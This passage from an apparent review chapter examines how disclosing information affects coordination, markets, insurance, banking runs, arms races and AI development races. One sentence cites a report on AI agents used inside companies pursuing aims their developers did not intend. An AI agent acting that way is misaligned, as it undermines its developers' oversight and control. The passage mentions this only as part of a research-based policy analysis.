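| 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Some students gave the public signal as much weight as in equilibrium, or more, so Cornand and Heinemann repeated the calculation with the mix of weights they had observed. Better public information still helped, but this result depended on students whose weights fitted no level of reasoning, some of whom ignored one of their signals. Without these students, better public information again did harm in some cases where $r$ was above 0.75 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one.

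These welfare calculations are based on how the students weighted two equally precise signals. The students never saw a public signal that was less precise than their private ones, the case that worried Morris and Shin.

Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014), in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, tested that case with 108 participants in Lyon, who played in groups of six. Private signals were always within 10 of the hidden number, while the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20 of it. Participants first gave their best estimate of the number, with no reward for matching anyone:

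| Largest error in the public signal | Correct average weight on it | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

People relied too little on a good signal and too much on a poor one. They then played the matching game. When $r$ was 0.85, the equilibrium weight on the poorest signal was 0.39, but most of the 12 groups with that value of $r$ gave it a weight between 0.5 and 0.8.

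Those weights are high enough to make estimates less accurate. The poorest public signal has four times the error variance of a private one, so someone who always gives it a weight of $w$ has an expected squared error of $(1-w)^2+4w^2$, compared with 1 for someone who ignores it. At a weight of 0.36 the error is 0.93, so the signal still helps a little. Above 0.4 the signal does harm, and at 0.6 the error is 1.6. In this experiment, the wish to match other people made a slightly useful signal harmful.

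According to Cornand and Baeriswyl's summary of Dale and Morgan (2012), subjects made better decisions when they received an extra low-quality private signal, but they gave too much weight to a low-quality public signal, which reduced welfare.

People underestimate how much others will rely on a public signal, which makes disclosure safer than the theory suggests, but they also overrate poor signals, which makes it riskier. When the public signal is good, both mistakes lead people to rely on it too little, so overreaction is unlikely to be a problem.

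Later experiments support part of this account. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) traces the weak response to public signals partly to limited reasoning and partly to people paying too little attention to the signals. *Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2020) finds that subjects mostly behave as the theory predicts, except when their private information is much more precise than the public signal.

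### Known thresholds, recommendations and proof

Information can also help groups cooperate. In an experiment published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of ten to pay into a common fund, and everyone lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups that knew only that it lay within a wide range paid in much less and almost always fell short. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold is known, each member has a reason to pay because one missing contribution can cause the loss. When it is uncertain, each contribution changes the odds only slightly, and members are tempted to leave the cost to others.

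Recommendations that hide part of the truth may work less well than the theory of information design predicts. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, tested such a rule online with 2,600 people. The rule was designed to maximise the group's welfare by revealing only part of what was known about people's private benefits. In theory it should have beaten full information, but it did no better. The partial alert in the AI disclosure game may also underperform, because it too relied on people responding exactly as the designer had calculated.

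In a 2022 study, Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego ran a game like that of the prosecutor and the judge. They varied how firmly the sender was bound to a plan for what to reveal, and whether he could lie or only withhold the truth. In theory, commitment makes a sender more informative if he could otherwise lie, and less informative if he could otherwise only stay silent. Senders moved in both predicted directions, but many responded less than predicted. As a result, messages that had to be true conveyed more than messages that could be false, even when full commitment should have removed the difference. This gives regulators a reason to require verifiable evidence instead of relying on a promise to report according to a plan.

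Voluntary disclosure also unravels less completely in the laboratory than in theory, because subjects are not suspicious enough of silence. If Ivo reacted like them, Hana could keep some of the benefit of a hot-weather forecast by staying silent.

### An AI race between strangers online

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, the two companies simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe development also earned a company 1.4 extra points that round, whatever its rival did. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

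The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would act unsafely less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. The difference in unsafe behaviour between the two risk levels was close to zero.

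The payoffs suggest why. The next table gives a company's expected points in a nine-round race, followed by how often participants were actually unsafe after the first round:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival that is always safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

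A player who chooses one unsafe round against a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half. Even in the riskiest treatment, that round carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. As in the static race model without luck, a tiny lead decides the winner, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent barely weakens the incentive to play an unsafe round.

People were somewhat less careful when the maximum risk was 10 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. (One caption in the paper reverses the difference, but the averages are clear.) The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the first results and ran it later with a different mix of people, which weakens the comparison. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent treatment, but only 23 per cent in the other. Participants in the 10 per cent treatment also had little reason for restraint,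 since two companies that were always unsafe earned slightly more than two that were always safe.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had made one in the previous round. Among players who had just played safe and were roughly level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled if the rival had just made one. The preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, gives a smaller increase, of about a third, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$).

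The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just been safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 21 or 26 per cent, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the player's first move. Only the 26 per cent estimate was statistically significant, and only just ($p = 0.048$). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the analysis estimated that being further ahead raised the odds of another unsafe choice.

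Even a firm link between falling behind and recklessness could be explained by the rules of this game, in which only a winner could suffer a setback. A company with no hope of winning could be unsafe in every remaining round and collect 1.4 extra points each time without risk. Some players who fell behind may have noticed this. In the race models, by contrast, a disaster hurts both sides.

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model of a population that uses four strategies. One always plays safe, one always plays unsafe, and the other two copy the rival's last move, differing only in whether they start safe or unsafe. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three risk levels, but it fits best when a strategy's success has very little influence on whether it spreads, which suggests that a lot of the play was noise.

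### Varying what players know about a rival

Every participant in the race experiment could see the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The study therefore shows how people respond to information about a rival, but it doesn't test the effect of disclosure, because nobody played without the information. If players copy each other, seeing a rival's choices may spread restraint, as in the dynamic race models, but it may also spread recklessness. Finding out which effect is larger would require a comparison with players who cannot see their rivals.

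The existing game could provide that comparison with a few changes. Some pairs would see only each other's progress, some only each other's choices, some both and some neither. The news could also arrive one or more rounds late. A setback would have to cost both companies their earnings. To test whether players who learn they are close take more risks, as in the static models, the experimenters would also need to give companies different speeds, so that there was a hidden ability to reveal.

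Researchers could cheaply have language models play thousands of such races to help find the versions most worth running with people. The models' choices would be poor evidence of how executives or governments behave, since a model may have learned the textbook answer to a familiar game. They would be better evidence of how AI agents behave when firms let them make such decisions.

Small stakes limit all these experiments, but they are a particular problem for testing the Hirshleifer effect. People playing for a few pounds have little reason to want insurance, so they lose little when a forecast removes it. An experimenter could create that reason by paying participants in Cara and Dan's position the square root of their final harvest. Pairs who could pool their harvests before hearing the forecast would earn up to 2.24 each, while pairs who heard it first would average 2 each if they had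 no reason to share. If the second group shared anyway, out of fairness, the forecast would do less harm than Hirshleifer's theory predicts.

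## Evidence from markets, insurers and banks

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices concrete firms were actually charging. Until then, the firms had posted official list prices and given customers large, confidential discounts. The authority hoped builders would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers. Within a year of the first publication, prices had risen by 15 to 20 per cent.

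Economists treat such an episode as a *natural experiment*, an event outside their control that gives information to some people but not others. They usually compare the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

### Concrete in Denmark

The published figures covered 18 production sites in three regions. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) shows that average prices rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. Around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, prices changed little before the first figures came out on 8 April, but rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July. The largest discounts disappeared, and firms that had charged up to 30 per cent more or less than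 the local average ended up within 2 to 4 per cent of it.

Concrete keeps for only about two hours in the lorry, so fewer than five sites can usually reach a given customer, and the same few firms compete for years. A firm that gives secret discounts can win orders until its rivals find out. Publishing prices exposed the discounts within months. A trade association could hardly have done the same, because such a firm also has reason to misreport its prices.

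A building boom probably does not explain the rise. Production grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994, but the industry had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher, firms used only about 41 per cent of their production capacity and 62 per cent of their delivery capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the authority published nothing. Prices did rise less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the sites, and in northern Jutland, where the sites were too far apart to compete much. That pattern fits their explanation. But the Aarhus region makes up about 70 per cent of the national index, so the 19 per cent figure mostly reflects that one region. The authority stopped publishing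 in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

### Petrol in Chile

In 2012 Chile's government required petrol stations to report every price change to a public website within 15 minutes. The website covered the Santiago region from March and the whole country by July. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used this gradual rollout to compare stations already on the website with those not yet on it, and found that disclosure raised margins by 9 per cent on average. The margin is the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale cost, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage.

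The effect ranged from a rise of about 12 per cent in the poorest areas to a fall of 4 per cent in the richest. Luco traces the difference to how much drivers searched, using data on where people looked up prices on a phone app. Margins were lower where people searched a lot. In his model, publishing prices makes a price cut less profitable because rivals notice it sooner, but more profitable because more drivers notice it too.

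Using the website would not have fully protected most drivers from the rise in margins. Always finding the cheapest station within 3 kilometres would have saved a driver 5.4 pesos a litre compared with choosing at random, but the average margin rose by about 6.5 pesos.

By July every station had joined, so the direct comparison lasts only a few months. The stations also belong to just four groups of regions with different starting dates, which makes it harder to rule out coincidence. But the estimate stays between 8 and 11 per cent whichever city Luco leaves out. The evidence about searching is weaker, because drivers may search more when they expect prices to change, and some of the searches may have come from station managers checking on their rivals.

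### Supermarkets in Israel

Since May 2015, Israel's supermarket chains have had to post online the price of every item in every shop. The heads of two chains had opposed the rule, warning that it would help chains coordinate. Ater and Rigbi (2023) found in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* that prices instead fell significantly.

Their 2019 draft puts the fall at 4 to 5 per cent. Ater and Rigbi had hired a survey firm to record the prices of 69 products in 61 shops before the rule took effect. They compared these with four other sets of prices:

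- the same chains' online prices, which were already public;
- different products in the same chains, whose prices a consumer organisation already published;
- overlapping products in drugstores, which were exempt from the rule;
- overlapping products in small grocery shops, which were also exempt.

Each comparison has a flaw. For example, the chains set their own online prices and may have changed their online strategy at the same time. But no single flaw affects all four comparisons, and all four gave similar results. The change in data source could affect all of them, since the earlier prices came from the survey firm and the later ones from a price-comparison website. Ater and Rigbi checked this against official price data and found similar results.

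Shoppers hardly used the comparison websites, but journalists used the new data to run price surveys much more cheaply. Discount chains quoted these surveys in their advertisements. Prices fell most at the more expensive chains.

### Why the results differ

Each disclosure informed both buyers and sellers. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) note in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* that such information can help buyers choose well but also help sellers collude.

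| Market | Who mainly used the information | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Sellers | Prices up 19% |
| Chilean petrol | Sellers, except where drivers searched a lot | Margins up 9% |
| Israeli supermarkets | Journalists and discount chains | Prices down 4–5% |
| German petrol | Drivers | Prices down 1–2% |

The German figure concerns a 2013 rule that made station prices available on comparison apps. Economists who compared German stations with French ones found that prices fell, although other changes in either country could have affected the result. Germany's competition authority had reported in 2011 that the large chains were already watching each other's prices, so the rule mainly informed drivers.

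*Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* studies signs on an Italian motorway that show drivers the prices at the next four stations. Luco cites an estimate that margins fell by 20 per cent on average after signs of this kind went up.

Concentration explains less of the difference. All the markets in the table had a few large sellers, and food retailing in Israel was among the most concentrated in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Within Israel, prices fell more where a shop had little local competition, but in Chile the number of nearby rivals made no clear difference. Governments rarely order firms to publish prices in a market that already has many competitors, so these cases cannot show what would happen in such a market.

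The effect may also change over time. Luco describes research on Perth, Australia, where stations must announce the next day's prices. The stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate through these announcements, so a study that ended after two years would have missed the effect.

Taking information away from one firm can also raise prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies petrol retailers who had all received detailed data on each other's prices until an antitrust settlement cut one of them off. Competition weakened and margins rose. Without the data, the firm could no longer react quickly to its rivals, which committed it to its own prices.

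The two restaurants in the oligopoly section illustrate this. On an evening of average demand, if each can keep adjusting to the other's price, both end up charging 8 and earning 64. Suppose Jana can no longer see Karl's price but he can still see hers. She charges 8.57, knowing that he will respond by charging 8.14. She then earns 64.3 and he earns 66.3, so both gain from her ignorance, while diners pay higher prices.

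### When only the buyer knows the risk

When customers know their risk but insurers don't, people at high risk buy more cover at a price that doesn't reflect it, which economists call *adverse selection*. When insurers know the risk too, premiums follow it, which causes the Hirshleifer effect. Adverse selection should therefore appear in who buys cover, and the Hirshleifer effect in how widely premiums differ.

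Huntington's disease gives a clear example of adverse selection. It is an incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leaves people needing care for years. A child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene, and since 1993 a test has been able to show whether the child has inherited it. American insurers that sold long-term care cover did not ask applicants about family history or genetic risk.

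Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic adverse selection*, found that carriers of the gene were up to five times as likely as other people to hold this insurance. Their 2009 draft gives the shares:

| Group | Share with long-term care insurance |
|---|---|
| General population | 10% |
| People with an affected parent, mostly untested | 25% |
| People who know they carry the gene | Nearly 50% |

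People in the general sample were 58 on average, while those with an affected parent were in their forties. Older people buy more of this insurance, so the age difference probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The best comparison is between people who tested positive and people who tested negative, because inheriting the gene is a matter of chance. Ownership was 30 percentage points higher among those who tested positive, and it rose mostly after the test.

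However, only 91 people took the test during the period studied. Oster and colleagues could not see the results, so they inferred 67 of them from later symptoms or from what people said about their own risk. They also cite a trial in which people who learned they had a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease bought more long-term care insurance.

### When the insurer knows too

Oster and colleagues' figures also show how large the Hirshleifer effect could be. They calculate that long-term care insurance pays back 82 cents per dollar of premium for an ordinary customer, $2.40 for a 40-year-old with an affected parent, and $3.96 for a known carrier. If insurers adjusted each person's premium until it paid back 82 cents again, the premiums would be roughly as follows:

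| What the insurer knows | Premium, as a multiple of the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| That a parent had the disease | 2.9 |
| The test result | 4.8 for a carrier, 1 for a non-carrier |

The second and third rows have the same average because half of those with an affected parent are carriers. Once an insurer knows about the parent, learning the test result only replaces a fixed premium with a gamble between two premiums, which is the Hirshleifer effect. Learning about the parent, by contrast, ends a subsidy from the insurer and its other customers.

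Whether secrecy is better for customers depends on how many of them know that they are at high risk. In a model by Oster and colleagues, a single insurer sells to everyone while this group is small, and customers as a whole are better off if test results stay secret. When the group reaches about 3 per cent of customers, the insurer earns more by charging a price that only high-risk people will pay. Showing the insurer the test results would then help everyone else and leave high-risk customers no worse off. Oster and colleagues estimated in 2009 that existing genetic tests would put only about 0.1 per cent of people in the high-risk group.

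Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, compare the harm from adverse selection with the harm from reclassification risk in ordinary health insurance. They used data on the medical costs and insurance choices of a large employer's staff to simulate a market in which insurers compete. When insurers could not use health information, healthy people left the more generous plan until nobody could sell it. When insurers could use some health information, the loss from the risk of being reclassified was about five times the loss from adverse selection. These losses are simulated and depend on the estimate of how much people dislike risk.

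Some home insurers also know more than others about wildfire risk. Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, compared insurers that assess risk house by house with others that use cruder measures. In risky areas, the insurers with cruder measures charged relatively high prices or sold no cover. They had reason to fear that they would end up insuring the houses that better-informed rivals had priced higher. A detailed public map could remove that fear. But owners whose houses turned out to be riskier than expected would then pay more, and few could have insured themselves against that increase.

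### Banks named in 1932

During the Great Depression, American banks could borrow in secret from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency set up to support them. Without federal deposit insurance, depositors lost part or all of their money when a bank failed, according to James Butkiewicz of the University of Delaware. In August 1932 the clerk of the House of Representatives unexpectedly began publishing partial lists of the borrowers.

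Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. A 2017 draft with the same title also reports that the effect wore off for the banks named first once later lists named others. The comparison would be misleading if the listed banks were weaker to begin with, since they might then have lost more deposits anyway.

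Publication also changed which banks borrowed. According to *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019), weaker banks kept using the agency, while stronger ones turned to another lender that still kept their names secret. Being on the list would then have been a stronger sign that a bank was weak. Suppose ten sound banks and ten weak ones borrow, so that half the banks on the list are weak. If eight of the sound banks go elsewhere, the weak share rises to 83 per cent, and depositors have more reason to leave any bank on the list.

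New York later provided the reverse experiment. After a national bank closure in 1933, the state's regulator stopped publishing its banks' balance sheets for two years, while the federal regulator kept publishing those of national banks. *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2019) finds that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits in 1933 than the national banks. The two kinds of bank may have differed in other ways, but the gap closed in 1934, when deposit insurance gave savers less reason to care about balance sheets. Both episodes fit the theory that a deposit works as insurance only while savers don't investigate the bank.

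### From lost deposits to social losses

None of these estimates measures the loss to society. Suppose a listed bank and an unlisted bank each hold 100 dollars. If savers move 5 dollars from the listed bank to the unlisted one, the banks end up with 95 and 105. If savers instead take 10 dollars out of the listed bank and hide it at home, they end up with 90 and 100. Comparing the two banks gives a gap of 10 dollars in both cases, but the banking system has lost nothing in the first case and 10 dollars in the second.

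After the government closed the banks in 1933, it let some reopen sooner than others, and savers took early reopening as a sign of strength. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) finds that banks that reopened late suffered for a decade. But the money that moved between banks and towns had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered.

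The same problem arises with prices. Higher margins move money from drivers to petrol stations, and society as a whole loses only if people buy less petrol or waste effort looking for it. Luco had no data on the volume of petrol sold, so he could not calculate that loss.

A race for a single prize differs from all these markets in two ways that more data of the same kind would not change. Publication could raise prices because a petrol station that cuts its price faces the same rivals next week, and they can respond. That threat disappears if the race ends when someone wins. The estimates are also averages over many stations, shops or banks, whereas a race between two or three developers would happen once.

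## Historical cases and the disclosures of AI developers

The closest precedents for a race between AI developers are the twentieth-century missile, space and nuclear programmes. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with four cases, sorted by how much the rivals knew and how far behind the laggard was. The table shows how much risk they think the laggard took in each case.

| | Laggard close behind | Laggard far behind |
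|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low | The missile race: high |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

The overall pattern of the cases matches the static race models, though the details fit less well. In these models, secrecy leads weak teams to cut safety, and publicity leads closely matched teams to do the same.

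### Missiles and satellites

In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States rushed to build its own because it thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly disclosing what it had. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

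According to the same paper's figures, the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built more than 95 per cent of them after learning that it was ahead. The political scientist Desmond Ball attributed that build-up largely to domestic politics and bargaining with the armed services. President Eisenhower had doubted the Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles before 1961, partly because American spy planes had found little sign of so many. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of risk in this model, which is about skipping precautions while developing a new technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such races from races to build more of an existing weapon.

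The space race began in the same month, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its rocket, the R-7, was also the first Soviet intercontinental missile. The table therefore puts the same two countries and the same rocket in opposite corners, one where the Soviet Union is far ahead and hides its abilities, and one where it is slightly ahead and displays them.

Sputnik is still the best of the four cases for the claim that publicity speeds up a rival. The United States tried and failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded at the end of January. From 1964 to 1966 it spent over 4 per cent of its federal budget on its space agency. But underestimating the Soviet Union, the explanation Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, may not have been the only reason for Eisenhower's earlier lack of urgency. The historian Walter McDougall argued that Eisenhower cared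 more about establishing that satellites could legally fly over other countries than about being first.

It is harder to show that the space race made anyone less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but that was in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. Two accidents in 1967 are better evidence. A fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in a new spacecraft with known faults. Both programmes were under pressure to meet schedules, though by then ten years had passed since Sputnik.

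### South Africa and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit secrecy with preventing a race, because rivals didn't know how far the country had got. (They call the first bomb thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission weapons.) The secret was only partly kept. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and foreign governments pressed South Africa not to test there. Describing South Africa as close behind the leaders is also odd, because each superpower had many thousands of warheads. Its neighbours had no nuclear programmes, so they couldn't have started a race even if they had known about the bombs.

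In the fourth case, most countries accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for help with civilian nuclear power. According to the paper, they don't race because everyone can see that they would lose. Many of them also had an ally's protection, feared sanctions, or had no use for a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, which the paper offers as examples of restraint, had both run secret enrichment programmes and joined the treaty only in the 1990s, after reassuring each other by setting up joint inspections in 1991. They were close rivals who became more open, which the table labels dangerous, yet their competition ended. Both had also returned to civilian rule, which may have reduced their enmity.

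Nobody measured the gaps or the enmity independently, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's departure from the pattern to high enmity. The cases were therefore fitted to the model more than explained by it. Suppose each of the four cells had ten possible cases, and a coin flip decided whether the risk in each case was high or low. Someone looking for one matching case per cell would still find a full set more than 99 per cent of the time.

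### When physicists stopped publishing

In 1939 physicists published freely on nuclear fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb, but a group in Paris refused and published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to keep sensitive papers out of their journals.

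Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a little extra effort seemed unlikely to decide anything. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. (Their dates conflict, since they say American scientists were publishing major results as late as 1942 but also concealing them from around 1940.) But Szilard asked for secrecy when the uncertainty was greatest, because he feared Germany. War broke out between his request and the committee, so the case cannot separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity.

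Secrecy may have slowed Germany's work on a reactor. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists got a worse result from impure graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The static race models leave out this benefit of secrecy.

But the silence was also informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. Ivo made the same kind of inference when Hana didn't show him her weather forecast. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive.

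Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a letter to President Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.) By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and this news reached the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but the others continued and tested a bomb in July 1945. In the race models, a leader that learns its rival is far behind takes more care, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down after its main rival dropped out.

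### Why states resist inspection

Inspectors who can verify that a state has kept to a treaty may also learn where its weapons are and how to destroy them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A treaty must allow enough access to catch violations but not so much that it helps an attacker, and for some weapons no level of access meets both conditions. Iraq in the 1990s is one of their cases. The United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998, and press reports soon after revealed that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

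An agreement to pause AI development could raise a similar problem. An inspector with full access to a laboratory could confirm that it had stopped training new models, but might also learn methods that would help a rival. Measuring only how much computing power the laboratory used would reveal less but make cheating easier to hide.

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in 2008 that ambiguity about whether a state is armed can deter an attack and make weapons less necessary. Suppose a large power gains 4 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. Half of the small states it faces have weapons, but it can't tell which. An attack then has an expected payoff of −1, so it attacks none of them. If every state had to accept inspections, the large power would attack the unarmed half, so those states would have reason to arm before the inspectors came. Ambiguity protects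 them without the expense of arming, much as sharing a grade with strong banks protected weaker ones.

South Africa planned to use ambiguity in this way. According to the political scientist Peter Liberman, its strategy was to admit nothing at first, then tell Western governments privately if it came under serious threat, and test a nuclear bomb openly only as a last resort. Saddam Hussein said after his capture that he had resisted inspections partly to hide his weakness from Iran. But his ambiguity did not deter the United States, which invaded in 2003 believing he had weapons of mass destruction.

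Publicizing a violation can also lead to more violations. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in 2018 that a state which learns of others' cheating may conclude that keeping to the rules is dangerous. Suppose five states have signed a ban. One cheats whatever happens. The second will cheat if it knows of one violation, the third if it knows of two, and so on. All five cheat if every violation becomes public, but only one does if the first violation stays secret. Publicity works better when it shames the first state into stopping. Carnegie and Carson use this reasoning to explain why governments sometimes keep quiet about nuclear violations they discover.

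### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has contained a threshold of this kind since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

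Anthropic's policy on pausing development depends on its position in the AI race. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses make information about rivals directly relevant to safety. News of a careless release could lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, and news that a competitor had caught up could remove Anthropic's reason to pause. Suppose two developers each pause only when they lead by at least three months. If both know the size of the lead, neither pauses when it is one month, but the leader can pause when it is six. If capabilities are secret, the leader may wrongly pause with a one-month lead or wrongly race with a six-month lead. Whether disclosure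 helps therefore depends on the size of the lead, as in the static models.

The texts show what the companies say they may do, but readers can only infer how the companies would act under pressure. A company could decline to use such a clause, or cut corners without invoking it.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

To know its position, a developer needs to know what its rivals have built, not only what they have released, because a release can come months after training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

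The best-known public measurements would not have revealed that gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. It covers public models, and METR adds some of them well after release and omits others. In May 2026 METR published a pilot report on the risk that AI agents used inside companies pursue aims their developers did not intend. Fudenberg and Koh cite that report as evidence of the gap between internal and public capabilities. In their model, this gap makes it harder for firms to hold back together.

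The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build, test and protect most advanced models, especially those used only inside companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to discover which internal systems exist or what they can do. A regulator may need to know that a system exists before it can demand information about it.

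The gap between the models AI developers use internally and those they release could widen. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. Keeping a model internal could speed up its developer's own research and would stop rivals from training a cheaper model on its outputs, which is called *distillation*. But companies need revenue, employees leak information, and interviewees described a culture of boasting about new capabilities, all of which work against secrecy. The interview results show what a small group expects and don't measure what companies do.

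Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report what their internal models can do, how they use the models, what safeguards they have, and who is in charge of the models. Only the first directly reveals the gap between rivals. The others mostly concern conduct, though heavy use of AI in research would also suggest that a developer was moving fast. Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each, and suggest that developers could use the framework for both public documents and private reports to regulators.

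### How companies have reacted to rivals' releases

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later OpenAI released its o3-mini model. It is an inference that R1 changed the date, and OpenAI had already said in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January.

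Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. In early December, news organisations reported that Altman had told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company faced a "code red" and would delay other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 soon afterwards. The memo is good evidence that a rival's progress changed OpenAI's priorities, but it does not show that the company tested GPT-5.2 less than it otherwise would have.

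The most direct evidence about precautions is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past. People familiar with the process blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. The report concerned competitive pressure in general and didn't link the change to any one disclosure.

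Governments' reactions are also hard to tie to particular news. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and in July 2025 his administration published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. But the American government's talk of a race began before R1. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended in its 2024 report a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

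### Washington and Beijing

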